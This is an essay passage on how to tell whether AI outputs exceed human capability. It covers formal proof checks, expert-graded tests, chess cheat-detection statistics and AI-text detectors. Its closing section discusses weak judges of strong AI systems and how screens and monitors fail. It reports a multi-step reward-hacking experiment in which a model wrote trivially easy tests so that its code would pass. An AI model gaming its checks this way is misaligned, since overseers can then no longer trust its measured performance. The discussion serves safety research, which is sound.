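All four finished without errors the day after the release. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports a similar rebuild of the formal proof about matrices, also with two kernels. These checks don't require anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein was still writing a readable account of the Riemann argument. Its second draft ran to 265 pages and left the main inequality dependent on 13 unproved statements.

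To compare the two claims, let *x* be a proof of a theorem *t*, and let *T* be a time limit.

- *Correct*: every step of *x* follows from the axioms and the steps before it.
- *Unreachable*: for every group of humans, and every way they could have spent the time *T* without AI, they would not have found any proof of *t*.

A computer can check whether *x* is correct by going through its finitely many steps. Unreachability, however, depends on all the ways that any human might have worked, almost none of which will ever be tried. It also depends on every possible proof of *t*, including ones much shorter than *x*. So even if *x* is too long for anyone to read, people might still have been able to prove *t*.

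Humans have already found simpler proofs of some AI results. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted follow-up proofs within days, aiming for simplicity rather than the best possible bounds. Although they had seen the AI's result first, their papers are a reason not to judge a theorem's difficulty by the length or strangeness of its first proof.

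A candidate for an independent human proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists. On the day of Alpöge's release, Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, posted a draft by Alessandro Masullo that proposes a proof of the same general version and is "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been studying it for months. Its status is uncertain. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems within hours, and Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Conrad as saying that the draft is "undergoing major revision". If the proof holds up, the theorem was within human reach all along. If it fails, we learn little about what other people could have done.

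Estimates of how long humans would have needed vary widely depending on which period of past progress we use. Between 1969 and 2024, humans lowered the upper limit on *ω* by 0.44, from 2.81 to 2.371. At that average pace, the remaining 0.12 would have taken about 15 years. But most of the progress came early. Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had already reached about 2.376 by 1990, and at the pace since then, the remaining 0.12 would have taken more than 800 years. Neither estimate allows for someone having a new idea.

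Experts' surprise is somewhat better evidence. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a proof that *ω* exceeds 2 to be much easier than a proof that P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in the field. Bill Gasarch, another computer scientist, writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had thought the true value might be 2.25, but it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. This suggests that the field was far from a proof, so the result probably exceeds what the best team could have done in a few years.

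It shows much less about a longer period. Gasarch compares the case to trisecting an angle with ruler and compass. For centuries people were sure this was impossible, but they had no proof and no idea what one would look like. Pierre Wantzel finally proved it in 1837. If a machine had printed the proof in 1800, 37 years earlier, mathematicians might well have concluded, wrongly, that it was beyond human ability.

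### Speed and cost leave no trace

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once on 6 October 2026. No human team has produced major results at anything like that rate. Speed may well be where AI exceeds people most clearly, but a finished proof doesn't show it, because a proof that took an hour can contain exactly the same symbols as one that took ten years.

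To judge whether an output exceeds what the best team could do in a week, we have to know when the work started. We can't infer that from release dates. OpenAI's two proofs about *ω* came out 53 days apart, but work on the lower bound may have begun long before the first release. A tester can fix the starting time by writing a new problem, keeping it secret and publishing it at a known moment, so that an answer arriving an hour later took at most an hour.

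An output also doesn't show its cost, which depends on the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab spends $1,000 on each of 10,000 open problems and solves 372 of them, which comes to about $27,000 per solution. If three mathematicians solve one such problem in two years at $100,000 a year each, their solution costs $600,000, about 22 times as much. But if the lab spends $100,000 on each problem and produces the same 372 proofs, each solution costs about $2.7 million and the mathematicians are cheaper.

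### Tests scored against experts

Most tests of AI compare its answers with those of human experts. David Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that such tests stop working once a system is better than the experts. He imagines someone in 1970 who measures chess programs by having grandmasters grade their moves. This would have worked for decades, because a program whose moves a grandmaster disliked really was weaker. It would have begun to fail by the late 1990s, because the winning move was no longer always the one a grandmaster would have chosen.

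Such a test measures agreement with the experts, as the test of the stone-sorting network did, and a small calculation shows when that becomes a problem. Suppose the test consists of yes-or-no questions, the experts' answers are right a share *q* of the time, and the system is right a share *a* of the time. If their errors are independent, the system agrees with the experts when both are right or both are wrong, so its score is

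*s* = *a*·*q* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

With experts who are right 90% of the time, the scores look like this.

| System | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the experts but makes its own errors | 90% | 82% |
| Better than the experts | 95% | 86% |
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Copies the experts, errors included | 90% | 100% |

If the errors are independent, the score keeps rising until the system is perfect, so the test still measures ability above the experts' level. In that case Manheim is too pessimistic. But developers often train systems on experts' answers, and those systems will learn some of the experts' mistakes. If a later version stops making those mistakes, its score falls from near 100% towards 90%, and a developer who trusts the test may discard the better version.

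Manheim gives the example of an AI that detects a cancer no radiologist can see. The test counts this as a false alarm. If the patient develops a visible tumour a year later, somebody still has to connect it to the earlier scan. An AI's treatment recommendations are even harder to check, because doctors won't prescribe a drug they consider wrong, and so nobody finds out whether it would have worked.

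A test can also fail to distinguish between top scorers. If a human and an AI both answer all 50 questions on an exam correctly, each could still have a true error rate of up to 5.8%, by the formula for runs without a failure. One might miss one in twenty such questions and the other one in a million, and only a longer or harder exam could tell them apart.

### Contests

Chess programs can play one another, and the rules determine who wins, so nobody has to understand the moves to know the winner. Manheim thinks people learned this way that chess programs had become much stronger than grandmasters, and that this method works only where there is competition.

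A contest ranks only those who take part, under the conditions of that contest. A program that beats every human entrant at one hour per game might lose to a team with a month per move. Some other fields allow similar comparisons. On 23 November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. This means that the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix can't be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with *n*. As Aaronson explains, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least roughly like e to the power (log *n*)^(4/3), while OpenAI's gives the power (log *n*)^(5/4). Anthropic's bound is stronger because 4/3 is larger than 5/4, which readers can see without relying on taste.

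Two essays on justice have no such number, so somebody has to read them and decide which is better. The result then depends on the same human judgment that the contest was supposed to replace.

### Problems with checkable answers

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, and a tester can make them as hard as they like. One example is to multiply two secret prime numbers of 1,000 digits each and ask for the factors. Checking an answer takes a fraction of a second. A system that found the factors on an ordinary computer, without stealing them, would have exceeded every published method. (It would still not follow that no human could invent the method it used.)

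But a check covers only the property that somebody thought to specify. Lean can confirm that *ω* is 9/4, but not that the paper is readable or that its authors noticed everything of interest in it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, found another major result in the 111-page paper that OpenAI had not pointed out. Circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different need a number of parts that grows faster than the length of the list. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were at most proportional to that length.

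Zamir also called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated". The output exceeds all earlier human work as a proof, but many graduate students could have written it up better, so anyone who calls an output "beyond human level" has to say in which respect.

The model did not mention the extra result, and Zamir concludes from this that people are still needed to decide which ideas matter. That may be true, but this paper is weak evidence for it, because the model's task was to find the exponent, not to list what else might interest a specialist.

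### Long-open problems

An old open problem is a better test than a new one because people have already tried and failed to solve it, but nobody counts the attempts. If 30 strong teams have failed independently, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 9.5% per team. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the next 30 teams would succeed is 95%. Real teams also tend to try the same methods, so 30 failures may give little more information than five.

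The problem of colouring the plane shows how little a problem's age can reveal about whether it is beyond humans. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years people knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the minimum to five, using an arrangement of 1,581 points. In 2026 OpenAI raised it to six. Going by age alone, someone in 2017 would have had as much reason as someone in 2025 to think further progress was beyond humans, but a human made progress the following year.

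Since at least 1981, mathematicians have studied colourings in which each colour has to cover a region with a well-defined area. OpenAI's AI used a weaker form of this idea to reach a conclusion about all colourings. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had at first assumed that the AI had made a clever search for a larger arrangement of points. The method it actually used is good evidence that it did more than search faster than people. But the ideas it combined were already in the human literature, and a person might have combined them.

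Open problems also run out, because once a solution is public, later models may have been trained on it, and the problem is no longer a valid test for them. Nearly all the problems that have both a long record of failed attempts and agreed criteria for a solution are in mathematics and neighbouring fields.

Open-ended work usually lacks everything these methods need. Suppose an AI drafts a constitution for a new country. The AI has no opponent to beat, and no program can check whether the draft is good. The country might find out in 50 years, but by then it would be hard to separate the constitution's effects from those of everything else. Nobody has failed at this exact task before, either. Even if the draft were better than any human could write, readers could judge it only by their own ideas of a good constitution, and they might think its best clause was a mistake.

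## Screens in use: chess and AI-written text

Chess officials and people who check essays for AI both rely on discriminators. Chess officials use them to test whether a player's moves are better than the player's rating allows, and so whether the performance exceeds a capability band. Essay checkers instead try to tell whether a machine wrote the text, regardless of its quality.

### From a rating to a z-score

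Most tournament players have an Elo rating, a number calculated from their results. Someone rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. Grandmasters are typically rated 2400 to 2600. In May 2024 Magnus Carlsen was the only person above 2800, while the best chess programs, called engines, were above 3500.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the method that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses to detect help from engines. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, set out its core. In outline, the method works like this:

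1. A strong engine evaluates the possible moves in each position, in units of a pawn.
2. The player's rating determines two numbers. The sensitivity, *s*, describes how well players of that rating notice small differences between moves (lower is better). The consistency, *c*, describes how reliably they avoid bad moves.
3. The model combines these numbers with the engine's evaluations to give the probability that such a player chooses each move.
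4. The probabilities of the engine's first choice, added up over all the positions, give the expected number of agreements with the engine.
5. The same probabilities give the standard deviation of that number.
6. The *z-score* is the actual number of agreements minus the expected number, divided by the standard deviation.

For the third step, let *δᵢ* be how much worse move *i* is than the best move, and *p*₀ the probability of the best move. In the 2011 version, the probability of move *i* is

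*pᵢ* = *p*₀ raised to the power exp((*δᵢ*/*s*)^*c*),

and *p*₀ takes whatever value makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a position has three sensible moves, and the second and third are 0.1 and 0.4 pawns worse than the best. With *s* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5, the player chooses them with probabilities of 65%, 31% and 4%. A weaker player with *s* = 0.4 has probabilities of 51%, 33% and 16%.

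For the last step, let *rᵢ* be the probability that the player finds the engine's first choice in position *i*, and *M* the number of times the player did. Then, as Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write it,

*z* = (*M* − Σ*rᵢ*) / √(Σ*rᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*)).

Expected agreement rises slowly with rating, partly because many positions have an obvious best move that weak players also find. In *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained*, Regan (2025) puts it at 39% for a player rated 1400, about 50% at 2100 and 61% at 2800.

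Suppose a player rated 2100 makes 200 moves in a tournament, each with a 50% chance of matching the engine. The expected number of matches is 100, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If the player matches 132 times (66%), the *z*-score is about 4.5. Successive moves in a game are not independent, so Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers such scores by 10 to 15%, which leaves about 4. The player's match rate is also higher than we would expect of a world champion.

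FIDE uses two stages, a quick screening and a full test. The screening compares each player with broad averages for their rating. Only the full test, which takes hours of computing per game, accounts for how hard the player's positions were. It also counts agreement with moves that the engine rates equal best, and measures how much value the player's moves lost on average. Regan reports that a full test most often shows that the player had faced unusually clear-cut positions, which lowers the score.

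### Three honest players in every 100,000

If honest players' scores follow the bell curve, one honest performance in 31,574 reaches *z* = 4 by chance. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, estimates that notable tournaments produce about 100,000 performances a year, counting each player once per event. We should therefore expect about three honest scores of 4 or more each year, with a 96% chance of at least one.

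| *z* | Honest performances that reach it | Expected among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 161 | 621 |
| 3.00 | 1 in 741 | 135 |
| 4.00 | 1 in 31,574 | 3.2 |
| 4.25 | 1 in about 94,000 | 1.1 |
| 5.00 | 1 in about 3.5 million | 0.03 |

An official who picks the year's highest score and announces odds of 31,574 to 1 against fair play ignores how many scores it was picked from. The collector who shows an archaeologist the best of 100,000 stones makes the same mistake. Picking the four most suspicious games from a nine-game tournament is a smaller version of it.

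Regan calls this the "look-elsewhere effect" and warns about it repeatedly, but one of his examples seems to underestimate it. Three players in a 500-player tournament each score 3.54, which one honest player in 5,000 would reach. Regan adds the scores and divides by √3, which gives a combined *z* of 6.13, or odds of about two billion to one against all three being honest. He writes that even after allowing for the effect, the confidence that somebody cheated remains "astronomical". But these three were the highest scorers among 500, and the chance that at least three of 500 honest players score 3.54 or more is about 1 in 6,500. If the 100,000 performances a year came from 200 tournaments of this size, this would happen by luck about once in 32 years. That is far weaker evidence than odds of two billion to one, though still good reason to investigate.

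The share of flagged players who are honest also depends on how common cheating is. Regan estimates that 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 cheat online. If 100,000 in-person performances included ten by cheats, and every cheat scored at least 4, the test would flag ten cheats and three honest players. For 100,000 online performances with a cheating rate of 1 in 50, it would flag 2,000 cheats and three honest players.

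### The official thresholds

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024), which took effect on 18 November 2024, set three thresholds. Even without other evidence, a *z* above 4.25 online or above 5.00 over the board creates a presumption of cheating, which the player has to rebut if FIDE brings a case. A *z* of 2.50 or more can support other evidence, such as a hidden phone. The rules allow other methods, but Regan's was the only one FIDE had approved.

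FIDE writes that the online threshold gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 against fair play. FIDE aims for the "comfortable satisfaction" that sports tribunals require, which it interprets as 99 to 99.9% confidence.

Those odds also depend on how many cheats the test catches, though Regan argues that they don't. In his example, 600 of 30,000 online players cheat. At *z* = 4 there is about one false positive, so the odds are 600 to 1 if the test catches every cheat. If it catches only a tenth of them, he says, an honest player's chance of a false positive also falls to about a tenth of what it was, so the odds stay the same.

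This seems to be a mistake. Regan calls a test "safe" if the scores of honest players follow the bell curve. In a safe test, one honest player in 31,574 reaches *z* = 4, regardless of how many cheats do. If the test catches 60 cheats instead of 600, the odds that a player who reaches 4 cheated are about 60 to 1, or 98.4%, just below FIDE's range. The over-the-board threshold has the same weakness. With a cheating rate of 1 in 10,000, *z* = 5 gives odds of about 350 to 1 if the test catches every cheat, but only 35 to 1 if it catches a tenth of them.

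FIDE has relied on such evidence for about a decade. Its ethics commission found statistics decisive in FIDE's first disciplinary cases to consider them, which concerned tournaments in 2014 and 2015. FIDE has also punished people for making accusations outside its procedures. In July 2026 it announced a two-year ban, with the second year suspended, for the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who had publicly linked other players with cheating. The commission did not decide whether Kramnik's statistical method was valid, because he had not fully disclosed it.

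### Checking a one-in-a-million claim

Regan checks the test mainly by resampling. He assembles artificial "Frankenstein Players" from real games presumed honest, usually in sets of 4, 9 or 16, and computes their scores. Over millions of trials, the scores should follow the bell curve. According to the University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 6A*, notes for a course on the subject, validation has to establish this kind of safety.

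These trials are good evidence about ordinary scores, but weaker evidence about extreme ones. To confirm directly that at most one honest performance in 3.5 million reaches a score of 5, researchers would need about ten million independent honest performances with no such score. At 100,000 performances a year, that would take a century. Resampling produces millions of trials much sooner, but it reuses the same games, so the trials aren't independent.

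Combining games from different people in a trial can also hide the effect of inaccurate ratings. Some players are stronger than their ratings and others are weaker, so these differences partly cancel out. They don't cancel out when all the games come from one underrated player, because that player is underrated in every game.

The trials also don't measure how many cheats the test misses. Measuring that would require many games in which investigators knew who had cheated and when, and such games are scarce. So the estimate of the chess screen's false positive rate is much better supported than the estimate of its detection rate.

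### What short and long samples do

When the sample is short, even blatant cheating can be impossible to establish from the moves alone. Suppose again that an honest player has a 50% chance of matching the engine on each move, and that cheating raises this to 70%. If we ignore the downward adjustment, the test performs as follows.

| Moves analysed | Average *z* of the cheat | Chance of exceeding 2.50 | Chance of exceeding 5.00 |
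|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (one game) | 1.9 | 31% | 0% |
| 100 (about four games) | 4.0 | 95% | 11% |
| 200 (about nine games) | 5.7 | over 99.9% | 76% |

A player who matched the engine on all 22 moves would score only 4.7, so no result in one such game could cross the over-the-board threshold on this measure. Regan prefers at least 100 moves even for screening.

A very long sample can instead flag an honest player, because the effect of a small rating error adds up. The expected excess grows in proportion to the number of moves, but the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. On Regan's figures, 200 rating points are worth about three percentage points of agreement with the engine. An honest player underrated by that much would have an average *z* of 0.9 after nine games, but 5.1 after 300. Some people play that many games in half a year of online events, and Regan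 warns that the test isn't designed for samples that large.

Children are the most likely victims because they improve faster than their ratings rise. When the pandemic froze official ratings, Regan estimated players' real strength by adding about 15 points a month for teenagers and up to 25 or 30 for younger children. In large tournaments, more than half the entrants often needed such a correction. The correction is sensible, but it makes the predicted "honest" performance depend on a rough estimate of how fast children improve.

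### Following a player from game to game

Turk and Polson propose a test that accounts for the order of moves. Regan's formula adds up agreements, so it does not measure how a player's accuracy changes as positions become harder or easier. Their test measures this change in each game and compares it with the change in the player's honest games.

It also lets officials check the result after every game. Each game contributes a factor that is large if the game is unusual and below 1 if it is ordinary, with an average of at most 1 for an honest player. Officials multiply the factors and flag the player if the product reaches 100. By Ville's inequality, an honest player has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however many games they play.

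In simulations, the test flagged none of 400 honest players over 60 games each. It caught 98% of cheats with strong engine help, half of them within about 14 games, and 46% of those with moderate help, but almost none of those with slight help. These results are encouraging but preliminary. Turk and Polson programmed their simulated cheats to show the pattern that the test looks for, and nobody knows how common that pattern is among real cheats.

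Officials can monitor any number of games without a correction, but they need one when they monitor many players. Turk and Polson wrongly include players when they write that officials can monitor "arbitrarily many games and players" without a correction. If officials watched 100,000 honest players, a 1% risk for each would allow up to 1,000 false accusations. To keep the chance of even one false accusation below 5%, they would have to raise the threshold from 100 to two million. By the paper's formula, catching a typical strong cheat would then take about 46 games instead of 15.

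A player can also win more games without playing much more like an engine. Keren (2026) found in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* that two moves of expert help per game raised the average score from about 0.51 to 0.82 in simulated games between engines of equal strength. Two moves per game provide little evidence for a screen based only on moves, which is a good reason for FIDE to accept other evidence alongside a lower *z*.

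### Why chess suits this kind of test

Few fields besides chess could support a test as precise as Regan's. Ratings measure each player's ability, so officials know which band to compare the moves with. The records are huge, and Keren notes that the website Lichess alone adds roughly 100 million games a month. Each position has a limited number of legal moves, so the model can assign a probability to every one. Engines are far stronger than any person, so officials can use them to evaluate even a world champion's moves.

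An archaeologist with a disputed flake has none of these advantages. Nobody knows how skilled the maker was, the record of what monkeys produce comes from a few places, and no machine can work out the best blow. Essays are in between, because there are enormous numbers of them, but writers have no equivalent of an Elo rating and there is no agreed best next sentence.

### Who can spot AI-written articles

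People who check text therefore look for signs of the maker instead of measuring quality. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) tested how well people and programs do this, using 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. AI models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles, so that the topic would not reveal the author.

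Four annotators who rarely used AI, or never used it for writing, did little better than chance on the first 60 articles. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five annotators who often used AI for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones.

Those five went on to judge all 300 articles. The table compares them with several automatic detectors, including the commercial programs Pangram and GPTZero.

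| Judge | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the five experienced annotators | 99.3% | 0% |
| The same annotators individually | 59.3 to 97.3% | 1.3 to 12% |
| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% |
| Binoculars, an open-source program | 66.7% | 1.3% |

The majority vote made one error in 300 articles. It remained accurate when the AI articles had been paraphrased or when a model had been told to make its writing seem more human. One annotator caught none of the 30 articles written under that instruction, but the other four caught nearly all of them. The majority vote caught all 30, and Binoculars caught two.

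The annotators looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. Inexperienced annotators tended to treat any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI.

This is strong evidence that experienced readers could recognise articles written by 2024 AI models. The main doubt is how many people can do it, because Russell and colleagues found one excellent annotator first and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The later batches were a fair test of those five people, but five is too few to show that frequent AI users in general are this good.

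The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles, as the table shows, but its true error rate on human writing could still be about 2%. A 2% rate matters when few texts come from AI. If 50 of 1,000 student essays were AI-written and Pangram performed as it did here, it would flag 49 of those 50 but also 19 of the 950 human ones.

### Non-native writers and unfamiliar text

Early detectors misclassified human writing as AI-written far more often. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven of them on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors attributed about 61% of these essays to AI. They correctly classified nearly all the essays by American eighth-graders.

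The likely cause was the detectors' reliance on *perplexity*, which is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. AI text tends to have low perplexity, but so does the writing of someone with a limited vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the wording of the TOEFL essays, the share wrongly flagged as AI-written fell to about 12%.

Newer detectors rely less on perplexity alone, and the low false positive rates of Pangram and GPTZero in Russell and colleagues' test suggest progress. But that test used professional journalism, so it provides little evidence about language learners. Bradley Emi and Max Spero of Pangram reported in 2024 that their detector was not biased against non-native writers, though a company's test of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside test. A school with many non-native writers would do well to run its own test.

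Detectors can also fail on text that differs from their training data. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) compared many kinds of detector on two collections of human and AI answers to questions, matched for length so that a detector couldn't succeed just by noticing that AI answers are longer. The AI answers came from ChatGPT in one collection and from a smaller model, Mistral-7B, in the other.

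They report results as *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The best detectors were language models fine-tuned to tell human-written from AI-written text. They scored at least 0.994 on texts like those in their training data, but all of them did worse on the other collection. No detector of any kind did well on both new topics and new AI models. Detectors based on perplexity scored about 0.91, and so did GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model, when Baidya and colleagues just prompted it to classify texts from one of the collections.

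A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 catches only about a third of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%, if the scores of human and AI texts follow bell curves with the same spread.

The comparison covers older AI models and excludes commercial detectors such as Pangram, so it doesn't rank the tools available in 2026. But the drop on unfamiliar text probably matters more than any individual score, because AI companies keep releasing new models, and each is at first missing from the detectors' reference collections.

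### Can better AI make detection impossible?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection must get harder as AI writing becomes more like human writing. Their limit uses the total variation distance, TV, between the two kinds of text. A detector with a false positive rate of *x* has a detection rate of at most *x* + TV, and never more than 1. AUROC is the area under the curve of detection rates as *x* runs from 0 to 1, so it is at most

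½ + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.9, the limit is 0.995, so detection can still be nearly perfect. The limit falls to 0.875 at a TV of 0.5 and to 0.595 at a TV of 0.1, which is little better than guessing.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the limit but reply that TV depends on how much text the detector sees. Unless the two kinds of text are exactly alike, TV for a collection of independent samples approaches 1 as the collection grows.

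Suppose that 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human sentences contain a comma (invented figures). TV for one sentence is then 0.1, and a detector that checks only for a comma has an AUROC of 0.55. If the detector counts how many of 100 independent sentences contain a comma, its AUROC rises to about 0.92, and with 400 sentences it is 0.998.

Both results are correct and compatible. In practice, detection depends on how much text a checker has and how independent its parts are. Sentences by one author, like flakes from one core, provide less evidence than the same number from different sources. A school can pool several essays from one student, but only if it can assume that the same maker wrote them all. A checker can't get more text from a two-line product review. If an AI imitated human writing perfectly, TV would be zero for any amount of text.

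TV is at least the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a good detector is also evidence that TV is large. For the majority vote in Russell and colleagues' test, that difference was 0.993. Even allowing for the small sample, TV was probably above 0.9 for those articles, so the limit did not prevent detection of AI writing from 2024. AI companies mostly train their models to write helpfully rather than to reproduce the full variety of human prose, so TV need not shrink as models become more capable.

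### Recognisable is not the same as better

Even a perfect detector of AI style would not measure ability, because it should flag a clumsy paragraph written by a machine and pass a great novelist's best page.

The same separation exists in chess. Regan reports that in 2012 the former world champion Garry Kasparov distinguished five games by human masters rated about 2200 from five by engines weakened to the same level. The engines' games were recognisable although they were no better than the masters'. In *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, Regan, Biswas and Zhou found one statistical difference between human and computer play. Both make larger errors when either side is well ahead, but the effect is much sharper in humans.

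Rewriting can also remove an AI's style while keeping its achievement, as may have happened when Khanna, Putterman and Song rewrote an AI's argument about spanning trees. A text detector that classed their paper as human writing would correctly identify who wrote the sentences, but not where the main ideas came from.

High quality also doesn't identify the maker. The best chess move looks the same whether a grandmaster, an engine or a lucky beginner plays it. A very high *z* is strong evidence that a performance was better than the rating allows, but it can't show whether the player had help from an engine, had help from a stronger friend, or had an inaccurate rating.

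Honest players can appear to play above the level of any human if an analyst selects which of their moves to count. Regan looked at the 2024 Candidates tournaments, whose players had an average rating of 2627. On moves they made within five seconds, they performed at well over 3000, higher than anyone has ever been rated. On moves they thought about for at least ten minutes, they performed at about 2200. The most likely explanation is that players move quickly when the best move is obvious or they have prepared it at home, and think longest when the position is difficult.

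## Judge a producer that is stronger than its judge

Chess officials can check a player's moves with engines far stronger than the player, but people who judge the outputs of an advanced AI system may be weaker than the system. One proposed safeguard is to keep the system's outputs within the range of what humans produce.

AI companies already use a loose version of this. After training a language model on human text, they usually train it further by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards outputs that score well. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues note in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that developers of the leading models of the time penalised them during this stage for straying too far from the original model's predictions. In a stricter version, a judge would screen each output and block anything beyond the human band.

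The case for such a screen has three premises:

1. Seriously harmful outputs differ from what humans produce.
2. A judge can see the difference.
3. An output that passes the screen is safe to use.

If the first two were true without exception, the third would follow for any single output, though not for many outputs used together.

### Human work can be harmful

The first premise is false as it stands, because the human band includes forged invoices, computer viruses and dangerous medical advice. A screen that blocked only what exceeds the band would let these through. It would have to compare artifacts with the work of trusted people instead.

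Even that leaves the problem of scale. If trusted people cause serious harm with one output in a million, an AI system with the same rate that produces ten million outputs a day will cause serious harm about ten times a day without exceeding the band.

The aim behind an output also matters. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, imagine a human researcher who tries to do exactly what a malign superintelligence (a hostile AI far more capable than people) would do. It would be unwise to trust this researcher's work, even though a human produced all of it.

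The premise is still partly true. A working screen would block any harms that no human could cause, and these may include some of the worst imaginable.

### Strategies the judge could not have devised

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, write that its 37th move in the second game baffled top players, who at first took it for a blunder. After the game they understood that it was brilliant.

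The players could see that AlphaGo's move was unusual, but not whether it was good. A human-range screen checks only whether a move is unusual, so it would probably have blocked this one. AlphaGo would then have lost a brilliant idea without any benefit, since the rules of Go define winning. In open-ended work, a strategy that nobody understands may be good but new to people, or it may be bad and score well only because the scoring fails in unfamiliar situations. Farquhar and colleagues warn that people can't always tell which, or even notice that they need to ask.

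A strategy that looks ordinary is harder to detect. A grandmaster may play a quiet pawn move that a beginner could also have played, but for a reason the beginner would never think of. A beginner screening the game for moves beyond a beginner's ability would not flag this one.

A weaker judge has one advantage because some things, such as the factors of a huge number, are easier to check than to produce. Hubinger and colleagues suspect that recognising generated text is also easier than generating text that nobody can recognise as generated. But nobody has a complete test for harm.

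Another option is to use an AI system as the judge, but a system strong enough to produce an output may still judge it badly. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked four commercial models whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI messages. They attributed at most 7% and 14% of their own messages to AI, depending on the wording of the question. In a separate experiment, people distinguished the human and AI messages fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.82.

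The models may have encoded the difference between human and AI texts without using it in their answers. When Laubrock examined six open models, simple classifiers trained on their internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, while the models' own answers did not. The test was hard because the chat messages were only 25 words long and some had been revised to sound less like AI. The result is still a good reason to measure an AI judge's errors before relying on it.

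### Ordinary steps in an unusual plan

Suppose an AI system places one order a day with either of two equally good suppliers. No single order is suspicious. But if all 30 orders in a month go to the same supplier, a judge who looks at the whole month should ask why, because someone choosing at random would do this about once in 540 million months.

Looking at many outputs together helps here because the pattern is obvious. But every exact sequence of 30 orders, including meaningless ones, has a probability of about one in a billion, so a judge can't flag a sequence merely because it is improbable. The judge has to know beforehand which patterns would matter, and a judge who can't work out the plan may not know that.

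Farquhar and colleagues study a version of this problem that they call *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers would not want, through steps that work only in combination. In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

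The alternative, MONA, rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. The reward never depends on what actually happens later, so the system gains nothing from an early step whose benefit the overseer can't foresee. In the programming experiment, a model trained this way scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

MONA keeps a system's plans within what the overseer understands, which a screen on single outputs can't do. But it doesn't help against a single harmful step that the overseer approves by mistake, and it prevents the system from learning good strategies that no overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems much stronger than those of early 2025. They considered the dangers of the early 2025 systems limited and did not recommend it for them.

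### A producer that responds to the test

An AI system's outputs can change in response to a screening test, even if nobody intends this, whereas a capuchin doesn't flake stone differently because an archaeologist has started counting the scars.

One way is through selection. Developers who keep the outputs a judge scores highest will keep good ones, but also ones the judge overrates. Suppose, for illustration, that one output in 1,000 is harmful but scores higher than any harmless one. The chance of choosing a harmful output then rises with the number of candidates, just as a careless maker's chance of producing a good tool by luck rises with the number of attempts. It is 0.1% with one candidate, 63% with 1,000 and over 99.9% with 10,000.

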